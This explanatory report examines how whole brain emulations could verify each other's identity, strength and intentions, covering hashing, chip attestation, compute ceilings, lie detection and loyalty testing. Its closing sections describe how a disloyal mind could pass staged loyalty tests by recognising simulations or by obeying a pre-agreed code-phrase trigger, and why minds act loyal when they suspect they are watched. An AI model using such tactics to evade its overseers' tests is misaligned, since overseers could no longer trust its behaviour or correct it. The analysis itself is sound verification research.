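# Trust between whole brain emulations, and when cooperation pays better than conflict

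## What brain emulations are and why trust between them is a question

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain. No one has made one, but researchers would do it by scanning the brain in fine detail, building a software model of its cells and their connections, and running that model on a computer. If the model were good enough, the program would remember what the person remembered and decide as the person would have decided. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the approach in *Can software suffer?* (2014) as "copying the functional structure of biological nervous systems into software".

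Trust between emulations raises different questions from trust between humans because emulations are software. Two human strangers judge each other by faces, track records and the threat of law, and neither can look inside the other's head. Whoever controls the computer running an emulation can copy it, save it, restart it from an earlier moment, run it faster or slower, and read its internal state. Some of these abilities would help one emulation check another's word, and some would make betrayal easier or an attack quicker.

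### From a scanned brain to a running program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and modelling the two together on a computer. Recording requires a living animal. Electrodes pick up the signals of hundreds to thousands of neurons, and fluorescent indicators let a microscope film many more at a slower rate. Mapping happens after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the branches of every neuron through the images, and people correct the places where it has fused two cells or split one. This produces a connectome, a complete diagram of which neurons connect to which others and at how many points.

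A connectome doesn't record the strength of the signal at each contact, the way a contact changes with learning, or the effect of chemicals that spread through the whole system, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука on whether a wiring map is enough to run a brain. Functional modelling has to supply these. The modeller writes an equation for each neuron. In a simple version, the cell adds up incoming current, fires when the total passes a threshold, and starts again from zero. The modeller tunes the equation's adjustable numbers until the artificial neurons fire as the recorded ones did. Without recordings, the modeller must infer the numbers from anatomy, which leaves many of them undetermined.

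Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces the original's behaviour through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. This difference matters a great deal for trust, because even if a program has behaved like an honest person in every test so far, only sameness of internal causes gives much reason to expect the same in an untested situation. They count a model as "whole brain" when it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons, and treat faithfulness to the original as a separate matter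 of degree. They do not discuss whether an emulation would preserve a personality, although any talk of copies of a particular person depends on this.

### Where the science stands

Nobody has yet emulated even a small animal to this standard. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but attempts to reproduce its brain activity from that map have failed. Davy Deng, a doctoral student, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that wiring alone does not hold enough information. Work on the fruit fly is further along. A 2024 map covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A Berkeley group turned it into a running model, but had to give every neuron the same threshold and time constants because no one can measure them cell by cell. Tests in living flies partly confirmed the model's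 predictions about which cells make a fly extend its proboscis towards sugar. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems joined a brain model of this kind to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. A later map of a male fly's nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, led to many hobby projects in which virtual flies appeared to play video games. Mineault (2026) concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", having found that most of the projects with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

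Researchers have run large simulations at the scale of the human brain, but no one has emulated a human brain. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a 2024 run at Fudan University that simulated all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It covered about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of normal speed, and its wiring was extrapolated from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. *CerebroSim* (2026) reached 100 trillion synapses, also with wiring derived from brain imaging, but omits synaptic plasticity, the changes in connections that underlie learning. Schons, who led the 2025 survey, guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s, provided that an emulation of a brain with under a million neurons works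 first. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher, with the mouse taking ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more, which could mean the end of the century. Estimates for nearer milestones also differ. Schons sees a path to a full mouse wiring map in about five years, while the McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many individuals. Emulating a particular person's memories and character would be a further step, which he calls even more speculative.

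### How the question arose

Writing about trust between emulations therefore assumes that the technology works and applies economics, game theory or computer security to the result. *If Uploads Come First* (1994), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes an economy of copied minds, or uploads. It remarks that they might need better ways to trust each other, since an upload may control its face more consciously than a human does and torturing an upload would leave no direct physical evidence. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and that two powers that distrust each other could police a treaty with joint teams of their copies. Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) ties the danger to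 computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property in computing time, and destabilising if thieves can easily take it. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) develops his scenario at book length, now calling the copies "ems". It predicts that members of a clan, all the copies descended from one scanned person, would trust one another more than people today trust their families or identical twins. Caspar Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* observes that emulations could really play a game against their own replicas, which for humans is only a thought experiment.

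Hanson's book is the most detailed and so relies on the most assumptions, including that emulations are cheap and markets are competitive with little regulation. Oesterheld builds on the book but tentatively expects more regulation.

### Five things an operator can do with an emulation

Most of what follows depends on the fact that emulations can be copied. An emulated mind consists of stored values, so an operator can write the same values to blank hardware and start a second emulation with the same memories and habits. The two start out identical and diverge as soon as their experiences differ, so anyone who knows one copy well knows a good deal about the others. But copying also lets a group outgrow its neighbours as fast as it can buy computers, and a thief who steals one file has a copy of the person. In a 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an upload who loses a single copy to pirates and ends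 up with millions of copies doing forced labour.

Saving an emulation means storing a snapshot of it, called a saved state, from which an operator can start any number of identical copies. A fresh copy has just been started from a saved state and has no experience that other copies of that state lack. Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that emulations could afford to store a snapshot at least every five subjective minutes, meaning minutes as the emulation experiences them. Snapshots serve as backups, so an emulation can survive the destruction of its computer. They can also serve as evidence, because a court could examine an archived copy to learn what somebody knew and intended on the day of a disputed act, which no human court can do.

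Resetting an emulation means ending a running copy and replacing it with a new copy of an earlier saved state. Shulman points out that this makes a character test more useful. A human who passes a loyalty check in January may have changed by June, but an emulation's examiners could test many copies of one saved state, put only further copies of that state to work, and end each one before experience had time to alter its loyalties. The worker would forget whatever it learned on the job. It would also have to accept being ended, or its employer would have to force it, and Shulman notes that an emulation concerned for its own survival would rather escape.

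An emulation's speed depends on its hardware, and one on a faster machine experiences more subjective time in the same hour. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, from about a millionth to a million times human speed. A "kilo-em", his term for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, would have about eleven subjective months to prepare while a human negotiator slept for eight hours.

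The operator can also inspect the running program, because every value in it sits in computer memory, where instruments can read it without surgery and without the emulation noticing. Shulman imagined examiners who combine psychological tests and staged situations with direct observation of the software. Hanson expects two emulations to be able to read the surface of each other's minds by bringing matching brain areas into matching states. It is less clear how much inspection would reveal, because people could make emulations without understanding how the brain works. In 1994, Hanson compared uploading to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do line by line without understanding what the whole program does. An examiner might therefore have a perfect record of 86 billion neurons and still not know where to look for an intention to cheat.

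These powers belong to whoever controls the hardware, which is not necessarily the emulation itself. Hanson allows for both emulations who can veto copying and emulations held as slaves. An agreement between two emulations is worth little if a third party can reset either of them at will.

### Copies, near-copies and strangers

How much one emulation knows about another before checking anything depends on how they are related. Two fresh copies of one saved state have the same memories, values and skills, and they will tend to reason to the same answer if they face the same problem. But their situations can soon differ. If one copy hears that it now works for the seller and the other that it works for the buyer, they already have different information and perhaps different interests.

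Two copies of one person share everything up to the moment they split, but not necessarily anything after it. An hour apart may change them little, while twenty years on opposite sides of a border may change them in important ways. Hanson thought in 1994 that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. He added that copies might diverge by choice as well as by chance, because a member of a million-copy family would have a motive to be different from the rest. Oesterheld stresses that an emulation would commonly have several siblings who split off only recently, and that their choices would be especially strongly correlated. Human twins, by contrast, often differ considerably by their mid-twenties.

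Emulations of different people share no memories. They are most like human strangers, except that each could in principle let the other inspect it or test a copy of it. They might also have unusually detailed reputations. Hanson predicts that most wages would go to about a thousand clans that know one another very well, so an emulation meeting an unfamiliar individual would often know its clan. Knowing the clan would tell it something about the character of the person who was originally scanned, but less about what this copy has been through since.

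### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use a game called the prisoner's dilemma to study the conflict between private advantage and joint benefit. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are numbers that show how good each outcome is for a player. In each cell below, the payoff for the player who chooses the row comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
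|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, those payoffs fall to 1 and 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so a player who cares only about these numbers defects without needing to predict the other's choice. When both players reason this way, each gets 1, though each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other would also be worse than cooperating, because a player who alternated between 5 and 0 would average 2.5.

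Joint defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. A player that switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0. From joint cooperation, either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting, and if only one player cooperates, that player could move from 0 to 1 by defecting. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and self-interested players can get stuck with 1 each when joint cooperation would give them 3 each.

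The argument depends on several assumptions that may not hold for emulations. It assumes that the players choose independently, which is doubtful for two fresh copies in the same position. It also assumes that neither can inspect the other's program before choosing, and that they meet only once. Finally, the payoffs must include everything a player cares about. If a copy values its sibling's welfare as much as its own, the two may be playing a game with different payoffs, even though their physical options are the same.

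### Two groups and 100 units of computing capacity

This report uses a running example in which two groups of emulations, A and B, both claim the same 100 units of computing capacity. Either group could use the capacity to run more copies or to run its present members faster. They can reach a settlement, which is a division that both accept, or they can fight by hacking, sabotage or physical attack. A fight would destroy some of the hardware, leaving the winner with less than 100 units. Once the groups have agreed on terms, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means keeping to the terms and defecting means cheating while the other side keeps to them. The payoffs in this dilemma are not shares of the 100 units.

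Fighting destroys part of what two groups are fighting over, so if both could foresee the result, they would do better to agree on a division based on that result and keep the hardware intact. Much of the theory of war is about why groups fail to reach such agreements.

Part of the answer is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or aims and the other cannot observe. Suppose B demands 70 units and claims to have an archive of ten thousand saved states of expert hackers, ready to start. If the claim is true, A would be wise to concede a good deal. But B would gain by making the same claim with an empty archive, so A learns little from it. B could open the archive to inspection, but an inspector would learn how the hackers work and how to stop them. A may therefore refuse a demand it would have accepted had it known the truth, leading to a war that harms both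 sides and that neither would have chosen with full knowledge.

Even if emulations knew everything about each other, they would still face the commitment problem, in which a promise fails because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. Suppose that A and B know each other's strength exactly and agree on 50 units each, but A is much better at turning capacity into new copies. In a month A will be strong enough to seize B's half with few losses, so it will have a reason to break its promise even if it is sincere today. B may therefore prefer to fight now, while the odds are still even. Copying and speed make this danger greater than it is among humans, because a group of emulations could grow in weeks by a factor that takes a nation generations. One unusual remedy would be for A to keep restarting its leaders from states saved on the day they made the promise, though B would still have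 to find out who controls the resets.

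## Checking which mind is running and how much it can do

If A offers to keep restarting its leaders from states saved on the day they made their promise, B has to check whether the minds it deals with later started from those states. Computer security has standard tools for this, and they would work on an emulation much as they work on other software. B would also want to know whether the program behaves like the person it is supposed to be, and how much damage A could do if it broke its word.

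### Fixing a saved state with a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used example, produces 256-bit hashes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives a very different one. No one knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, and trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

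On the day of the promise, A saves its negotiator to a file and gives B the file's hash. B can't reconstruct the negotiator's mind from the hash, so A loses little by sharing the hash. If A later produces the file, B can hash it again or ask an inspector whom both sides trust to do so. A match means this is exactly the file A had that day. The file would be petabytes in size, but many machines could each hash a piece, and one could then hash the list of results.

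A matching hash is no evidence about whose brain the file came from. If A scanned a con man and labelled the file with the name of a respected judge, the hash would still match. To rule this out, somebody B trusts must have watched the scan and vouched for the hash made from it.

The hash also goes out of date as soon as the emulation starts running, because a second of experience changes the stored values. B could check the history of a negotiator that has been running for a month by replaying it. A keeps the starting state and a record of every input. An inspector starts a fresh copy from that state, feeds it the same inputs and checks that the final state has the hash A reported. The replay works only if the program is fully deterministic, including any random numbers. It also takes as much computing as the original month, and the inspector sees everything the negotiator saw.

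### Tying a running program to the hash

A may have the right file in its archive but be running something else. In attestation, the chip reports what it loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, a small fixed program in the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on up to the emulator and the saved state. The chip stores these hashes where later software can add to them but not erase them. B sends a random number, the chip signs it together with the hashes, and B checks the signature against the certificate. The random number prevents A from reusing an old answer.

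Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider the same technology as a way for rival states to check each other's AI work. They discuss secure boot, which stops a chip from starting unapproved software, and Confidential Computing, which shields a running program from the machine's operator. They think that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method they examine. For now, they expect a determined state to get around these features, because the supplier may be untrustworthy and researchers still need a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. With an emulation, B would also need a valid report from each of the thousands of chips running it.

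Even flawless attestation covers only the machines that B knows about. A could run a second copy of the negotiator on a computer it never mentioned, and that copy could plan an attack while the first negotiates. If A has extracted a signing key from a chip, or the manufacturer has given it one, A can also forge attestation reports.

A could also cheat without tampering with the program or the chip. It controls what the negotiator sees and hears, so it could run the correct saved state in a fake world where B has already broken the treaty. An honest negotiator with the correct hash would then retaliate because it believed B had broken the treaty. B can prevent some of this by having the chip certify an encryption key that only the attested program holds, so that B's messages reach the negotiator unaltered. But A could still withhold those messages or give the negotiator other false information.

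### Testing whether the emulation is faithful

None of this helps if the emulation was inaccurate from the start. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose testing emulations at two levels. Network tests check whether the artificial neurons match biological recordings in how often they fire, how the gaps between firings vary, and how groups of cells synchronise. These tests can catch faults in the simulation itself. For instance, if the software advances time in steps that are too long, neurons start firing in a synchrony that the real brain didn't have.

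Behavioural tests cover memory, planning, language and movement, as well as the person's private memories and professional skills. The examiners look for a match with the original rather than a high score, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too. They would also need to check that each test gives consistent results and measures what it is meant to measure. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as "necessary, but not sufficient".

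Checking an emulation against the original person is difficult because mapping the brain destroys it, so the only baseline is the person's results from tests done before death. Linssen and Koene suggest testing the emulation immediately after the upload, because losing a biological body may itself change someone's personality and goals, and examiners could later mistake that change for a fault in the model. This is sensible advice for someone who wants a faithful copy of themselves, but B needs to know how the negotiator will behave for as long as the treaty lasts.

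A faulty model could pass a short test and go wrong later. An afternoon of questions mostly tests how neurons respond to input over milliseconds and seconds, which modellers understand best. Learning depends on slower changes, as contacts between neurons strengthen and weaken over hours and grow or disappear over days and weeks. Biologists can't follow these changes contact by contact, because they can map a brain only once. A modeller might therefore get the fast rules right and the slow ones slightly wrong. The emulation would remember its childhood and pass its tests, but learn slightly wrongly from new experiences. The result might resemble the effects of long-term drug use, with altered moods and judgement in a still recognisable person. This is conjecture, since there is no human emulation to observe.

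Examiners could test an emulation for drift in a way they couldn't test a human candidate, by running spare copies of the saved state ahead of the negotiator. At five times human speed, a subjective year takes about ten weeks. If twenty copies each lived through a different year and all stayed close to their starting character, B would have some reason to expect the same of the next copy. The frequent resets that Shulman proposed would also limit drift.

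### How many copies, and how fast

A group's strength is roughly the skill of its members multiplied by the number of copies running and by their speed. The formula is crude, since a hundred copies working for a week can't always do what one copy could do in two years. But it is useful because hardware limits both the number of copies and their speed, and inspectors can count hardware.

According to a 2026 estimate, each emulation needs about 20,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI data centres. The number depends mainly on memory, because the chips must hold the state of every synapse and each chip has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

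The same estimate gives a top speed of about five times human speed. The software advances the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip must finish a step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step has to fit into 20 microseconds. Calculating the neurons' behaviour takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves 9 for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, each step would have only 10 microseconds, less than the calculation alone takes. Hanson's kilo-em, running at a thousand times human speed, would need very different hardware.

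Suppose B declares a site with 2 million H100-equivalents. At 20,000 per emulation, the site could run at most 100 emulations, and at five times human speed they would do 500 person-years of work in a year. B may well have the ten thousand expert hackers it claims in its archive, but no more than 100 could run on this site at once. A can work this out without seeing the archive or knowing what the chips are doing.

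The ceiling moves with the number of chips per emulation:

| Chips per emulation | Emulations on 2 million chips | Person-years per year at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 40,000 | 50 | 250 |

A should plan for the top row, because a safe ceiling has to use the lowest credible number of chips. That row is slightly too high, however. With half as many chips, each would calculate twice as many neurons, which would take about 22 microseconds a step. This would hold the speed below about 4.5 times human speed and bring the total to about 900 person-years. The central figure of 20,000 chips may also be too low. The estimate puts the state of the synapses at 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips, so the central figure appears to depend on a good deal of compression.

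Better software could change the calculation far more. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right program. About 15 H100s can reach that speed in ordinary arithmetic. If someone could make an emulation run on that little computation, B's site could run more than 130,000 minds. Nobody knows whether such a program could still be a faithful copy of a person, but a group planning an attack might not care. A would have to revise its ceiling whenever the software improved.

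### Finding hardware that nobody declared

The ceiling on the declared site applies no matter what B runs there. If a treaty allowed B to use only half the site for emulations, A would need to monitor the work itself, which is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate that a power meter alone can't rule out hidden work as large as a machine's entire declared capacity, although the strictest additional checks reduce the possible hidden work to about 6 percent of that capacity. B may also have other sites. All the research on finding them concerns agreements between states about AI, so applying it to emulations requires some arithmetic and assuming that emulations would run on chips similar to those used for AI.

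*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that undisguised computing sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable, mainly because satellites can see their cooling equipment. Below that size, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. The threshold rests on one analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. At 20,000 chips per emulation, an undisguised site big enough for even one would probably be detected. An emulation could be split among several smaller sites, but the delay in exchanging signals would slow it down.

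Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. A site of 100,000 could run five emulations. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say it would draw about 130 megawatts. They point out that some aircraft carriers have reactors of about that size and that a state might generate the power in secret. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge that a cheat would do better to hide a site underground or in a disguised industrial building than on the sea floor, but they don't dismiss the risk of underwater sites.

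Inspectors could also trace chips from the factories that made them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have a known corporate owner. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough to run 50 emulations. If B had them all, A's ceiling would rise from 500 person-years a year to 750, and to 1,500 if an emulation needed only 10,000 chips.

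These counts are quite uncertain. The ownership figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. In April 2026 it found that it had failed to subtract one company's chips properly, according to its *Changelog*. The error had inflated the category of other owners by about a million H100-equivalents, roughly the size of the whole stock of missing chips.

Smuggling estimates are similarly wide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, enough for 14 to 80 emulations. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents this gap as consistent with smuggling.

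No single method would be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though some would take heavy investment. A may be able to tolerate B hiding a few emulations if B's declared site already runs 100, but the same few would matter much more under a treaty that allowed B none.

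### A skill is easier to prove than its absence

Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, which arms control has long relied on measuring. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparably authoritative way to measure what an AI system might do, and an emulation's skills pose much the same difficulty.

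B can show that it has a good hacker by having the hacker break into a test system that A has built. If A has ruled out outside help and leaked answers, a success is hard to explain without skill. A failure could mean that the hacker lacks the skill or that it didn't try.

Suppose A thinks it equally likely that a given emulation is or isn't an expert. An expert who tries will pass the test nine times in ten, and a novice one time in a thousand. If the emulation passes, A should be 99.9 percent sure it is an expert. If it fails and A knows it tried, the probability of expertise falls to about 9 percent. But if an expert would always fail on purpose, a failure leaves the probability at about 50 percent.

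Examiners can catch some emulations that carelessly pretend to be less able than they are. Linssen and Koene note that people may fake bad results as well as good ones, and that test designers can build in checks for inconsistency and exaggeration. Someone who gets only 30 of 100 two-choice questions right has almost certainly recognised the correct answers and avoided them, since a person who was guessing would score that low only about once in 25,000 attempts. A more careful pretender would answer at random and look exactly like a novice. Examiners might do better by reading the emulation's internal state, if they knew what to look for.

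B also chooses which emulations to present. Even if A could establish that they were all novices, B might have a saved state of an expert elsewhere. Storing an emulation takes far less equipment than running one. Its 5 petabytes would fit on a few hundred large hard disks, which could be kept switched off in a cupboard. A therefore has to assume a high level of skill and rely on the limits on copies and speed. It can at least assume that an unmodified emulation is no more skilled than the best person anyone has scanned.

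### When silence is a sign of weakness

B might decline to show A anything, but A may still infer what B is hiding. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explain why, using examples of sellers who know how good their product is. A seller can prove the product's quality or say nothing, but can't prove anything false. Buyers therefore have reason to assume the worst about a seller who says nothing.

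The same reasoning applies to B if it wants to look strong. Suppose B's strength is 1, 2, 3 or 4, A considers each equally likely, and A concedes more the stronger it believes B to be. If B never revealed anything, A would assume the average, 2.5. A group of strength 3 or 4 would do better by proving it. Once A expects those groups to prove their strength, silence suggests a strength of 1 or 2, 1.5 on average, so a group of strength 2 will want to prove its strength as well. Only a group of strength 1 has no reason to, and A can infer its weakness from its silence.

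This chain of inferences breaks if a group loses enough by disclosing, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose B would lose 1.2 on the same scale by letting A see its hackers' methods. A group of strength 4 still gains by disclosing, since it ends up with 2.8. A then infers from silence that B's strength is 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. A group of strength 3 would get only 1.8 by disclosing, so it stays silent, and A can no longer tell it from the weaker ones.

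The argument also requires A to know that B has evidence to show. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), considered parties who might have nothing to disclose, which lets those with bad news stay silent and appear to have none. B, for example, might never have tested the people in its archive. If B could fake a demonstration, A would also have to treat the result as a possible bluff.

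A must also be suspicious enough of silence, and people often aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to another, who had to guess it. The first player benefited from higher guesses. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, but without repeated feedback, many guessers guessed too high when the number was hidden. Emulations of people would presumably start with the same tendency.

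Under a treaty that banned expert hackers, B would want to look weak. But a group without hackers can't prove that it has none, so B would have nothing to show whether or not it complied, and A could infer very little from its silence. If such proof were possible, B's silence would suggest strength rather than weakness.

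## Finding out what another emulation intends

B may have checked the hash of A's negotiator and counted A's chips and still not know whether the negotiator means to keep the agreement. If the negotiator already plans to cheat, its mind contains a plan for an examiner to find. But it may have no such plan and still be the kind of person who would cheat if the chance were good enough. If B asked, it would truthfully answer that it meant to keep its word.

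B could examine A's negotiator using the three methods Shulman had in mind: psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. But he was thinking mainly of a superorganism that picks its own staff and already has their saved states, which it can use as it likes. B would need A's permission, which A may refuse.

### What people can tell by talking

The easiest way to examine an emulation is to talk to it, but emulated examiners would start with ordinary human skill at detecting lies, which is poor. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether somebody was lying, in real time and without aids or training. According to *In their own words*, an article on victims of fraud, the judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 47 percent of the lies and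 61 percent of the truths, partly because people tend to assume others are honest. If B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the negotiator is lying, a verdict of "lying" from an average judge should raise it only to about 55 percent, and a verdict of "honest" should lower it to about 46 percent.

B can't do much better by looking for someone gifted at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo also analysed 247 samples for differences in skill. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports that their measure of consistency was 0.13, where 1 would mean that the same people always did best. Police officers, judges and psychiatrists do no better than novices, according to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*. If emulations can control their faces more consciously than humans, as Hanson suggested, lies would probably be little harder to detect, because *Research on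 Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* concludes that decades of work have found no reliable non-verbal cue to lying.

People do somewhat better at predicting what a new acquaintance will do. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had strangers talk in groups of three for half an hour. Each person then played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, choosing in private, and predicted that player's choice. Players cooperated 74 percent of the time. Their predictions of cooperation were right 81 percent of the time. Their predictions of defection were right 57 percent of the time, although only 26 percent of the choices were defections.

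These figures imply that the players foresaw about 40 percent of the defections and wrongly suspected about 11 percent of the cooperators. Their predictions carried some information, but not much: they were right about 76 percent of the time, and predicting cooperation every time would have been right 74 percent of the time. The players were also volunteers in a laboratory game, whereas A could pick a negotiator who is especially good at deceiving others.

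### Questioning many copies

Examiners could test an emulation more thoroughly than they could interview a human, because they can start a fresh copy for every session. No copy would remember the earlier sessions, so it couldn't adjust its answers to a repeated question as a human candidate would. B's examiners could offer one copy a bribe of 5 units of computing capacity, the next 10 and the next 20, to find the smallest bribe the negotiator would accept. They could also question several copies separately about the negotiator's story and compare their answers. Police do this with suspects because people who make up details on the spot seldom make up the same ones.

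They would need the saved state and the hardware to run it. Each emulation needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, which cost about $40,000 an hour to rent at about $2 per chip. At five times human speed, a session of one subjective day takes 4.8 hours, so twenty sessions would cost nearly $4 million. Renting the 2 million chips at B's declared site would cost about the same for one hour.

A is more likely to object that the saved state would reveal everything the negotiator knows, including the worst terms A would accept. Hanson describes a device that could avoid this, called a safe, which holds two short-lived copies and lets out only a single bit, such as yes or no. If both sides trusted the safe, A could put a copy of its negotiator into it with one of B's examiners, who might learn a great deal but could report only whether to trust the negotiator. Ending or resetting the examiner afterwards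 would erase everything else it had learned.

Even with full access, this kind of testing depends on what the negotiator can and will reveal. If A rehearsed a false story with the negotiator before saving its state, every copy made from that state would remember the story. An honest negotiator may also be wrong about itself, since few people know what they would do with a real chance to seize a rival's hardware.

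A could also send an honest negotiator and hide its plans from them. B's examiners would find that the negotiator sincerely intends to keep the treaty, even while the leaders who command A's hackers prepare to break it. B therefore has to test whoever has the power to break the agreement, which may not include the negotiator.

### Staged situations and how much they prove

In a staged situation, examiners start a copy of A in a simulated world, give it what looks like a genuine chance to betray B, and watch what it does instead of asking what it would do. They must control everything the copy sees and hears, and know enough about A's affairs to make the scene convincing.

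The value of a passed test depends on how often a disloyal mind would fail it. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the negotiator is disloyal. A loyal mind never betrays in a test, and a disloyal one betrays in any one test with probability 0.2. A disloyal mind therefore passes one test with probability 0.8 and twenty independent tests with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how likely it made the result, so after twenty passes the chance of disloyalty is 0.0115 / (0.0115 + 1), or about 1 percent.

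However, some disloyal minds might recognise the tests. If there is a 10 percent chance that a disloyal mind recognises every test and so passes them all, its chance of passing twenty rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0115, or about 0.11. The chance that a mind is disloyal after it passes twenty tests is then 0.11 / 1.11, or about 10 percent.

| Tests passed | Chance of disloyalty if no mind recognises the tests | Chance of disloyalty if a disloyal mind has a 10% chance of recognising them all |
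|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 16% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| 40 | 0.01% | 9.1% |

Further tests catch only minds that the tests can fool, so no number of them brings the chance below 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 percent. After the first twenty, B would gain far more by making its tests harder to recognise. Cutting the chance of recognition from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower this minimum to about 1 percent.

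A disloyal negotiator could recognise a test without being especially perceptive. Before saving the negotiator's state, A might agree on a code phrase with it and tell it to betray B only after hearing the phrase. B's examiners wouldn't know to include the phrase in their simulations, so every copy would pass. The negotiator might also recognise a simulation from a small mistake, such as a colleague who has forgotten an old joke.

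Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality. He predicts that they would be especially loyal in any unusual situation, because they would suspect a simulation. Passing a test would then be weaker evidence of loyalty, since a disloyal copy would also act loyal, but testing would still deter disloyalty.

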